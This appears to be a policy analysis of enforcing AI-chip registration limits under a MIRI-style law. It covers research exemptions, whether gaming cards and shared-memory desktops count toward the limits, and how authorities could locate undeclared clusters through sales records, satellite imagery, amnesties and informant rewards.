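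Many universities already give groups that contribute servers to the common cluster priority on an equal amount of computing, and let others use the chips when they are idle. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a National Science Foundation workshop, describes a department that added 48 GPUs to a pool that it now shares. A national facility could give the same priority to owners required by law to move their chips there.

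### Exempting research

A legislature could go further and exempt research altogether. The EU's AI Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, whatever its size. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead sets a limit, so a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine doesn't have to be declared.

Exempting research would defeat a datacenter-only rule, because training an experimental model is research. CSIRO's 444 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 26 days. An exemption would also let a company avoid inspectors by donating a cluster to a friendly university department and continuing to use it. Companies already give universities hardware and computing credits.

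The university might not even know what its machines were doing. In May 2020, intruders used stolen passwords to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries, apparently to mine cryptocurrency in at least some cases. Mining, like training, keeps processors busy for long periods. Several sites discovered the intrusions and shut their machines down, but only after the intruders had been using them.

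Exempting a whole class of institutions from monitoring would be a mistake, even if most of them are harmless, because cheats could use those institutions to avoid it. An exemption by quantity is safer, and the 16-chip limit already provides one. A law could add a second for clusters like the department's A100s, which exceed the memory limit but would need many years to complete a banned run. Universities could also have longer deadlines, free inspections and help with rent. Owners who received any of these would still have to register, so the authority would know where the chips are.

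### Researchers who fear losing independence

University servers are the only computing many academics can use without asking a company or a government. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, and Epoch AI found none from universities. A researcher who studies flaws in a company's models would be uncomfortable running the tests in that company's datacenter. The draft also lets inspectors require operators to declare what their chips are doing, so officials could learn about unpublished work.

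One reply is that having less computing does surprisingly little harm to research. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. The fifth of papers with the most GPU capability had at least 84% of the total capability but at most 32% of the citations. These findings ease concern about how much computing researchers have, but they don't answer the complaint about who controls it.

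Few academics would need permission to train their models. The largest model that Khandelwal and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion parameters, and training it takes roughly 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just over the threshold for approval. They estimate that training it would occupy eight A100s for 77 days. Only 17% of the academics they surveyed trained language or image models from scratch, and those models had under a billion parameters.

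Smaller runs could still be monitored, however, even though they wouldn't need permission. Scher and colleagues say that anyone may carry out these runs "without oversight or approval", but they also want continuous checks on all chip use at declared facilities. A researcher whose two servers had been moved to a declared facility would lose the privacy that a colleague with identical servers down the hall would keep.

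Those who do need approval face a greater risk, because an American and a Chinese inspector must both agree to a run and the draft doesn't limit their grounds for refusing. A Chinese inspector could block a study of censorship in language models, and an American one could block work that embarrassed an American company. The draft's restrictions on AI research would openly forbid some topics, which is a separate dispute, but inspectors shouldn't be able to use the approval process to forbid others without saying so. A law could require written reasons, allow refusal only for the size or method of a run, and treat a run as approved if the inspectors don't respond within ten days. It could also let researchers house their chips at a university or public facility rather than with a company they study.

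## Handling consumer graphics cards

By MIRI's measure, a top gaming card has about 40% of an H100's speed, and it costs far less. Shops sell these cards without recording who buys them, and nearly all buyers want to play games, edit video or run a small AI model at home. Someone could build a large cluster from gaming cards if a datacenter-only rule ignored them, but a rule that covered every card would require officials to track cards in millions of homes.

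Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024, most of them much slower than the top models. The best public evidence on how many people own the top models is the hardware survey by Steam, the online games shop. About 1% of the computers surveyed in 2025 had an RTX 4090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card of 2022. Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021, so gamers might own about 1.3 million of these cards. Together they would equal about 430,000 H100s, or 2% of the world's AI computing power. This estimate is very rough and excludes cards bought for AI work.

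### Speed, memory and price

NVIDIA publishes two 16-bit speeds for each card because the chip can keep its running totals in either 16 or 32 bits. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the generation launched in January 2025, performs 419 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals. It performs half as many with 32-bit totals, which are safer for training because they accumulate less rounding error. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with either.

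TPP is a peak figure, so the faster speed presumably counts. The last two columns of the table show how many cards it would take to exceed each of MIRI's limits, 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB.

| Card | Memory | Trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit (16-bit totals) | H100-equivalents | With 32-bit totals | Cards to exceed the speed limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 419 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 38 | 41 |
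| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 330 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 142 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 225 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 71 | 81 |
| RTX 4080 | 16 GB | 195 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 82 | 81 |
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 119 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 133 | 129 |

The memory limit matters most for the RTX 3090, where it halves the number of cards an owner can keep. If a regulator counted speed with 32-bit totals instead, an owner would reach the memory limit before the speed limit with every card in the table. For example, an owner would need 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the speed limit but still only 41 to exceed the memory limit.

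The advertised figures are much higher. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", a measure of the card's speed on sparse 4-bit calculations. An official who compared that with the H100's 989 would wrongly conclude that the gaming card was more than three times as fast.

MIRI argues that individuals are unlikely to exceed its limit because 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Exceeding it with gaming cards would be much cheaper. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gives a launch price of $1,999 for the RTX 5090, so 38 of them would cost about $76,000, not counting the computers needed to run them. Buyers have often paid more than the launch price, but a small business could still afford the cards.

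In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds that top consumer cards offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar as datacenter chips. But it estimates that datacenter chips would train a large model about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Consumer cards have slower memory, don't fit neatly into servers, and come with drivers that NVIDIA doesn't license for datacenters. IAPS thinks a determined engineering team could manage these problems.

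### Does a gaming card count as an AI chip?

MIRI's draft is inconsistent about whether gaming cards count as AI chips. It defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", which doesn't describe a gaming card, but the next sentence lists GPUs as an example, and gaming cards are GPUs. In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has these circuits but uses a different kind of memory.

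The reach of the 1,280 GB limit also depends on which kind of memory counts. MIRI's announcement described a limit on "high-bandwidth memory", but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory". Under the announcement's wording, a warehouse full of gaming cards would not count toward the limit, because the cards use ordinary graphics memory. The definition presumably takes precedence, but a statute should explicitly include graphics memory.

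Whether gaming cards count as AI chips also matters to people who own only one. The draft requires 14 days' notice and an approval for any transfer of AI chips. If gaming cards count, a teenager would have to meet both requirements to lawfully sell an old card to a friend. The draft also says that states will track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared facility, so no shop could sell a gaming card for use at home. This can't be the intention, since the draft elsewhere lets small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities.

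MIRI says it hasn't settled the boundary, and nobody has written the annex that is supposed to define it. One contributor to the related treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website expects desktop cards marketed for AI to count as AI chips, but holds this view weakly and would leave the question to the treaty's technical body. That may be reasonable for a treaty, but a national law has to settle the question before shops can know what they are allowed to sell.

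### A home computer, a café, a rendering farm and a mine

The table assumes that gaming cards count and applies the two limits literally. The hardware is invented but realistic. The last column assumes that training runs at half the cards' top speed at 8-bit precision, or at 16-bit for the RTX 3080, which can't train in 8-bit floating point. It ignores slow connections, so the real times would be longer.

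| Holder | Cards | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | One RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 32 GB | No | 76 years |
| Gaming café, 60 seats | 60 RTX 5080s | 14 | 960 GB | No | 2.3 years |
| The same café after an upgrade | 60 RTX 5090s | 25 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on both | 15 months |
| Film studio's rendering farm | 40 RTX PRO 5000s (48 GB) | 10 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on memory alone | 3 years |
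| Former cryptocurrency mine | 1,000 RTX 3080s | 120 | 10,000 GB | Yes, on both | 6 months |

The home computer isn't close to either limit, and a hobbyist with four RTX 5090s would have only 1.7 H100-equivalents.

The café comes under the rule because its cards are in the same building, even if the computers aren't connected and never run AI. Cheaper cards don't guarantee an exemption, since a café with 107 seats and 12 GB cards would exceed the memory limit. The owner would then have to move the cards to a declared facility and stream games back to the players, or sell enough cards to get below the limit, which would break the draft's ban on splitting clusters.

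Cafés still pose some risk. During the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, some cafés in Asia used their gaming computers to mine when they had few customers. Many cafés also load the same software onto every machine from a central server, so an owner could start a job on all 60 at closing time. But training only at night would take at least twice as long as the table suggests, and café networks are slow. It would be proportionate to ask the owner to register and promise not to link the machines for AI work, but not to make the owner move them.

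The rendering farm, a room of computers that draw the frames of a film, fits the rule better. Artists usually send it jobs over a network, so they could keep working if the machines moved. The figures above use a workstation card that NVIDIA sells with 48 or 72 GB of memory. A farm exceeds the memory limit with 27 cards of the smaller version or 18 of the larger. A studio would worry more about inspectors seeing an unreleased film than about the distance to its machines. Inspectors don't need to see the frames, and the authority could declare the existing room if the studio can secure it.

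The mine is the strongest case for including gaming cards. In September 2022 Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency that people mined with graphics cards, stopped using mining, and many warehouses of cards lost their original use. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began as an Ethereum miner. A mine already has the space, power and cooling for a training cluster. Its main weakness is networking. Miners typically connect each card through a single slow lane, so the owner would have to rebuild the machines to train a large model efficiently. With 32-bit totals, the run would also take 13 months instead of six. But 120 H100-equivalents is too much computing power to exempt just because the manufacturer sold the cards for games.

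### Desktop computers with shared memory

Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, describe how the film sound studio Skywalker Sound turned its editing computers into a training cluster. The studio has more than 200 Mac Studios with 128 GB of memory each, and estimates that at least 100 sit idle for 12 hours a night. Its engineers wrote free software that lets the Macs train one model together over a 10 Gbit/s office network.

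Sasso and colleagues linked 24 Macs, which trained a small image model (113.5 million parameters) 23 times as fast as one Mac could. About 5.5 Macs matched one A100, so they calculate that 200 Macs would match roughly 35 A100s. They haven't tested this, and they expect that with the standard settings the network would start to limit the Macs' speed at around 70 machines. Still, the test shows that an owner doesn't need special cables to combine ordinary desktops.

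Sasso and colleagues measured each Mac at 13.4 trillion operations per second at 32-bit precision, so 200 Macs equal about 5 H100s by MIRI's measure. Adding the separate AI processor in each machine, which Apple rates at 38 trillion operations per second, brings the total to about 9, well below the limit of 16. Even at the highest measured speed, 15.1 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the 200 Macs would need more than ten years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

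The memory limit gives the opposite result, because the 200 Macs have 25,600 GB between them, 20 times the limit. In an ordinary computer, the graphics card has its own memory, but in a Mac the main processor and the graphics processor share all the computer's memory. MIRI's definition doesn't mention shared memory. If all of it counts as accelerator memory, 11 of these Macs in a design office would be a covered cluster.

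The same reading would cover offices that have never bought an AI chip. Most recent laptops also have graphics processors that share the main memory, and many have a small AI processor. An office with 81 laptops of 16 GB each would have 1,296 GB, just over the limit. Counting only the memory the graphics processor normally uses wouldn't help much, because on a Mac the owner can change that amount with a single command.

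A better solution would be to count a chip's memory only if the chip has at least a tenth of an H100's speed. This would exclude the laptops and today's Macs but include every card in the first table. MIRI says the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a large model across small sites and makes it take five times as many sites. Using slow chips would be a poor way to evade the limit, because it would take thousands of machines. Faster desktops will eventually pass the minimum speed, so the authority would have to review it regularly.

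### Four ways to treat the cards

| Treatment | The café with RTX 5090s | The mine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt by product type | Exempt | Exempt | Owners can use or rebuild the cards for AI |
| Count every chip by performance | Covered | Covered | Includes businesses that will never train a model |
| Watch bulk sales | The seller reports the order | Missed, unless it buys more cards | Second-hand sales and cards sold earlier |
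| Change future cards | No effect until the next upgrade | No effect | Old cards keep working |

US export rules partly exempt consumer graphics cards based on product type. IAPS explains that top consumer cards need a licence for China but can qualify for an exception because they aren't "designed or marketed for use in data centers". This kind of exemption is easy for shops and customers to understand. IAPS recommends keeping the distinction for now, since nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around.

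Chip designers respond to performance limits. According to PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*, NVIDIA apparently made a slower RTX 4090 to fit under the US limits. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to fit under a limit but still allow AI work, she would control it "the very next day".

But people don't always use a card for its intended purpose. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild consumer cards for AI or datacenters by adding memory or changing their shape. Some workshops have sold RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory instead of 24, which cuts the number needed to exceed MIRI's memory limit from 54 to 27. NVIDIA's driver licence forbids using many consumer cards in datacenters, yet cloud customers can rent them. Spheron's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 Specs* advertised the RTX 5090 at $1.82 an hour in May 2026.

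IAPS also modelled a well-funded buyer and found that, over ten years, Chinese companies or agencies could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards, enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times MIRI's limit for a ban. IAPS calls the most extreme version of its scenario implausible because the US would probably react. A domestic rule that exempted all consumer cards would give regulators no clear power to do the same.

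Counting every chip by performance closes this gap, but it also counts the café's cards. A law could exempt any card in a computer that somebody sits at, as long as nobody links the computers for AI work. Cards in racks, mining frames and storerooms would count in full, whatever the manufacturer sold them for. An owner could try to disguise racks as workstations by adding screens and chairs, but an inspector would probably notice. The exemption works better in a domestic rule than in an export rule, because customs officers see cards in boxes and can't know where they will end up.

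Monitoring bulk sales would help the authority notice new clusters. The draft asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but that threshold is far too low for gaming cards. Three RTX 4090s just exceed it, so a parent buying one for each of three children would attract attention. A threshold of ten top gaming cards sold to one customer in a month would exclude nearly all families, and it would still be only about a quarter of the number needed for a covered cluster.

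The EU has a similar system for chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, including orders that are unusually large for a private customer, but for many common products they don't have to record ordinary buyers. Graphics cards would suit this approach because only a few companies design them. IAPS suggests that the US require those companies to check their buyers as a condition of the export exception. A patient buyer could still avoid notice by splitting purchases among several shops or buying second-hand, and the records would not cover cards sold before the system began, such as those a cryptocurrency mine bought in 2021.

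Changing future cards so that people can't cluster them would bother gamers least. NVIDIA has already moved this way for commercial reasons. Its gaming cards run at half speed when accumulating results in 32-bit precision, and the RTX 4090 lacks the fast connector that let owners join two RTX 3090s. IAPS notes that manufacturers want businesses to buy the more expensive datacenter chips, although that incentive could change if consumer cards became the only way to sell to China.

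Software restrictions have a poor record. In 2021 NVIDIA began selling cards that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction from one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Removing a connector is harder to undo, but the Skywalker test suggests that it wouldn't prevent clustering. The Macs in that test used an ordinary office network and still reached 96% of the ideal speed on a small model. Larger models need to exchange more data, so slow links would reduce their speed more.

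The most practical combination is probably to count cards in racks by performance, exempt cards at desks, and ask sellers to report large orders. New designs could make evasion more expensive, but they shouldn't replace the other measures.

### Where privacy and cost set the limit

Registering every gaming card would take a lot of staff time for little benefit. If each of the 35 million cards shipped in 2024 took an official ten minutes, registration would occupy more than 3,000 people for a year, not counting the time needed to check that the entries were true. Checking would mean visiting homes, and inspectors in the US generally need the resident's consent or a warrant to enter. Internet cafés and cryptocurrency mines are businesses, so officials could inspect them under a licence.

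Scher and colleagues put the cutoff in about the same place. Under their timetable, someone with a single H100-equivalent would never have to register; reaching 10²⁴ FLOP with that much hardware would take 32 years. The contributor to the treaty draft would accept a ban on top gaming cards if necessary, but thinks that banning ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible.

Better algorithms would make that line harder to maintain. If the computation needed for the same result keeps falling threefold each year, a run that would take 76 years on one RTX 5090 today could take two years if started a little over three years from now, assuming the model fits in the card's memory. If it falls tenfold each year, the owner could start such a two-year run in about 19 months. A government that had promised never to inspect home computers would then have to break its promise or accept the risk,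 unless it had already slowed algorithmic research.

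## Finding clusters that were not declared

A register lists only the chips that somebody declared. To work out how many are missing, the authority can compare it with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips:

Chips to find = chips made − chips declared − certified losses

Within one country, it would start with the chips delivered there and subtract exports too. The table shows an invented country where every chip is an H100.

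| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to buyers in the country | 500,000 |
| Exported since | −20,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | −5,000 |
| Declared | −450,000 |
| **Left to explain** | **25,000** |

Most of the 25,000 chips probably have an innocent explanation. Perhaps 14,000 are still in crates or with the companies that build servers, and 8,000 are in lots of 16 or fewer, whose owners don't have to register. That leaves 3,000 to look for. They could be a single cluster that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in four days, or 176 clusters of 17 that would each need almost two years. The authority can't tell which from the subtraction. Unless it keeps chips on the register after they are sold in small lots, it also has to estimate how many are in those lots, and a modest error in that estimate could exceed 3,000.

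### The worldwide figures

Koopmanschap and Barten do a similar calculation for the whole world with Epoch AI's data. Epoch had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company, which leaves about 4.5 million unattributed. The paper calls them chips, but the figures match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents, which put sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their top speed at 8-bit precision, according to its *FAQ*. The number of physical chips could be very different, since 4.5 million H100-equivalents could be 2 million B200s or over 14 million A100s. An authority would need to count each model separately.

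Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten say it "traced", but nobody followed those chips to their owners. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has said that its largest customers provide about half of its datacenter revenue, and Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For Google's own chips, Epoch gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the 1.4 million difference is almost a third of the unassigned remainder. A government that could order Nvidia, Google and Dell to hand over their delivery records would get much better numbers.

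Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but its *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The unassigned part has probably grown too. The same page says 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China, so the US would have by far the most chips to account for.

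### Why an unidentified owner isn't a hidden cluster

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as one group. The other 3.36 million remain after Epoch AI subtracts the owners it can identify. It thinks they mostly belong to smaller AI clouds, businesses that want their own machines, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the US. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller clouds, probably owns more than xAI, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 660,000. So a fifth of the 3.36 million could belong to CoreWeave alone, a well-known company that publishes its accounts.

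Many chips also spend months between the factory and the datacenter. Epoch AI counts a chip when Nvidia delivers it, often to a server builder. Assuming a delay of one quarter, it estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million were nearly as many as the unassigned remainder, though the big companies had presumably bought most of those 4 million.

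Some of the chips still unaccounted for may never have existed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports a formula error that failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, inflating the group by about 1 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which is about the size of Epoch's error. They treat this number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, which assumes that every identified owner declares all its chips.

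Comparing records has already exposed some large discrepancies. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page also reports a mismatch in customs records: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. These comparisons work for chips that cross a border, but if a company bought its servers at home, the authority would need the seller's invoices.

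### What is visible from outside

If the records don't balance, officials have to look for buildings that might house undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts (MW), can be found, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. The main clue is the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
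|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of that size, though smelters and cryptocurrency mines use as much power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of US businesses |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Among US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, 3% have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs a type of air-conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

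Koopmanschap and Barten support this with a test of Joshua Clymer's software, which looks for datacenters in satellite images. The software found every datacenter above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are a tiny sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might well have found one at 6 MW. Before relying on such software, officials would also need to know how often it wrongly flags ordinary buildings as datacenters, because inspectors would have to check each flagged building.

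The paper warns that its figure of 10,000 rests on a single study using open sources. The study shows that people can find sites of that size but leaves open whether they can find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

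Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a 10 MW site built two years from now could hold more than 25,000 H100-equivalents.

### Which tools work at which size

An authority looking for clusters in its own country can also use invoices, electricity bills and witnesses. In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues rate eleven tools at five cluster sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They give separate ratings for domestic authorities and for foreign inspectors checking that a state has declared everything. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than tests. A dash means they gave no rating, presumably because they expect little benefit.

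| Tool | Domestic authorities | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful at every size | Very useful at every size |
| Sales records | Very useful from 1,000 up, somewhat useful below | Very useful at every size |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat useful at 16 | The same |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful from 10,000 up, somewhat useful at 1,000 | The same |
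| Electricity data | Somewhat useful from 10,000 up | Very useful from 10,000 up |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat useful at 16 | Somewhat useful at every size |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful at every size | Very useful at every size |
| Monitoring illicit trade | Somewhat useful at 1,000, very useful below | Very useful from 10,000 down |
| Paying owners to move or sell chips | Somewhat useful at 1,000, very useful below | Somewhat useful at every size |
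| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16 | – |
| Tracking through firmware | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16 | The same |

Mandatory reporting gets the top rating at every cluster size, even though someone who wants to hide a cluster won't report it. It helps partly because most owners will comply, which leaves fewer clusters to look for. It also makes concealment easier to prosecute, because a company that signed a declaration that it had no servers can less credibly claim it forgot about 25 of them.

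Sales records show who first bought the chips. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of them from chip makers, distributors and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. If Dell sold a company 25 eight-chip servers two years ago and the company declared nothing, an official can write to ask where they are. The records are less useful once chips are resold, which may be why Scher and colleagues rate them lower for finding small clusters. Oddly, they rate them higher for foreign inspectors, who would see only samples. They may have been thinking of secret government projects, which they expect to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

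*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and others, 2025) points out that datacenters need many specialised components besides chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could also help reveal a site. This would work better for a purpose-built datacenter than for a few servers in an office.

Inspectors are most useful when they already have an address. Inside a large datacenter, they can immediately see what it is and compare its floor plan with the rooms they have visited. But a cluster of 16 H100s may be two or three servers in a building full of other equipment, and inspectors can't visit every office in the country.

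Electricity data can also narrow a search. Unlike most shops and offices, datacenters use nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do cold stores and telephone exchanges. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a datacenter. Electricity data seems useful for smaller clusters too if a domestic authority already has a name from the sales records, although Scher and colleagues see no use for it below 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 200 H100s in the basement draw up to 255 kilowatts, and a utility could quickly check whether the building uses anything like that much.

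Many people know about a large datacenter, including technicians, electricians and the firm that installed the cooling, but perhaps three know about a small one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still expects whistleblowers to be useful when a developer spreads its work over small clusters. MIRI makes the same argument about networks of tens of thousands of secret sites, because technicians would have to visit each one. This is persuasive for a big network, but much less so for a single company that keeps 24 chips in a back room.

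Sellers of illicit chips advertise to find customers, so monitoring the trade can reveal the sellers and sometimes their customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though the researchers thought the data were probably unreliable. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips isn't illegal within China, so the same search might find far fewer listings in a country that prosecuted sellers. Such a search would also miss an owner who bought chips before the rule and never sold them.

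### Penalties, amnesties and rewards

An owner deciding whether to declare a cluster will consider the chance of getting caught. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of chip smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this estimate partly on evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Nobody knows the rate for undeclared clusters, but the smuggling figure allows a rough calculation.

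If the company with 200 H100s declares them, it pays about $560,000 a year in rent. If it hides them for a year and has a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed about $2.2 million to make hiding more expensive on average. Forfeiting the chips, which cost $6.25 million, would be enough. At a detection rate of 10%, the expected loss from forfeiture falls to $625,000, only slightly more than the rent. These sums apply to a company that wants to save money, but someone determined to train an illegal model might risk almost any penalty.

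The best evidence on amnesties may come from American taxpayers with foreign bank accounts. They have to report the accounts to the Treasury if they total more than $10,000, and anyone who deliberately doesn't can owe a penalty of half the balance or more. Many ignored this rule for years because the government couldn't see foreign banks' records. In 2009, under pressure from US prosecutors, the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million and agreed to hand over the names of thousands of customers.

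The same year, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offered an amnesty. People who came forward could generally avoid prosecution by paying their back taxes and a penalty of 20% of the account's highest value. The penalty rose to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012, so owners gained nothing by waiting. By the time the IRS announced the end of the programme in 2018, more than 56,000 people had used it or its successors and had paid $11.1 billion. About 18,000 people came forward in 2011, but only 600 did in 2017. The fall could mean that the IRS already knew about most of the hidden accounts, or that the remaining owners had decided to risk being caught.

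Niels Johannesen and others used the tax records to estimate in 2020 that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Most of them didn't use the amnesty and started reporting their accounts without admitting that they had broken the rules before.

A chip authority should collect the sales records and announce that it has them before it opens an amnesty. It shouldn't ask owners for a confession. The fine for declaring late can rise, but it should always stay well below the penalty for owners whom inspectors catch. The amnesty should cover only the failure to register. If it also covered illegal training, an owner could finish a banned run and then avoid punishment by declaring the cluster.

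A foreign bank keeps records of its customers for as long as they have accounts, but the seller of a chip may know nothing about it after the sale. The threat of discovery would therefore be weaker for chips that have changed hands several times.

Rewards could help find undeclared clusters. In large cases, the IRS pays informants 15% to 30% of the money it collects. In 2012 it paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker whose information helped it pursue the bank. A similar share of the purchase price of 24 H100s would be $112,500 to $225,000, which is more than many technicians earn in a year. To discourage false reports from competitors, the authority should pay only after inspectors have found the chips.

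Birkenfeld also went to prison for his part in the tax evasion. A technician who had installed a secret cluster might fear the same, so the law should protect people who took part on their employer's orders and then reported it. MIRI says its draft offers incentives and legal protection to researchers who expose secret operations. The technicians who install the servers are the people most likely to know about a small cluster, and they would need this protection too.

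### The gap between 16 and 10,000

MIRI's rule would apply to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but people outside a site can reliably find only those with about 10,000 or more. A cluster too small to find reliably can still be dangerous, since one with 9,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours.

The rule may be unenforceable for the smallest clusters it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, they will monitor only the computing that people choose to show them. On this view, raising the limit to 1,000 or even 10,000 chips would give up little protection and spare thousands of honest owners the expense of complying.

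The other reading is that nobody should expect satellites to find small clusters, because declarations and sales records are the main way to find them. Tax collection offers some support for this. The IRS estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. A server bought new from Dell is more like wages, because Dell can also report the sale, while one bought for cash from a bankrupt cryptocurrency mine is more like income that nobody else reports.

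In a state with courts and cooperative sellers, the second reading seems right for most datacenter chips, since businesses usually buy them from a few large suppliers. The first reading is probably right for smuggled chips, chips that have had several owners, and gaming cards. How far the authority can enforce a limit of 16 therefore depends on how many chips are in each group, which nobody has measured.

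A government could cheaply estimate the share of chips that are missing before it chose a limit. It could pick 1,000 serial numbers at random from the sellers' records and send people to find each chip. If they couldn't find 30 of the 1,000, then probably between 2% and 4% of the whole stock is missing. Officials would also learn whether the missing chips had mostly disappeared from large datacenters or small offices.
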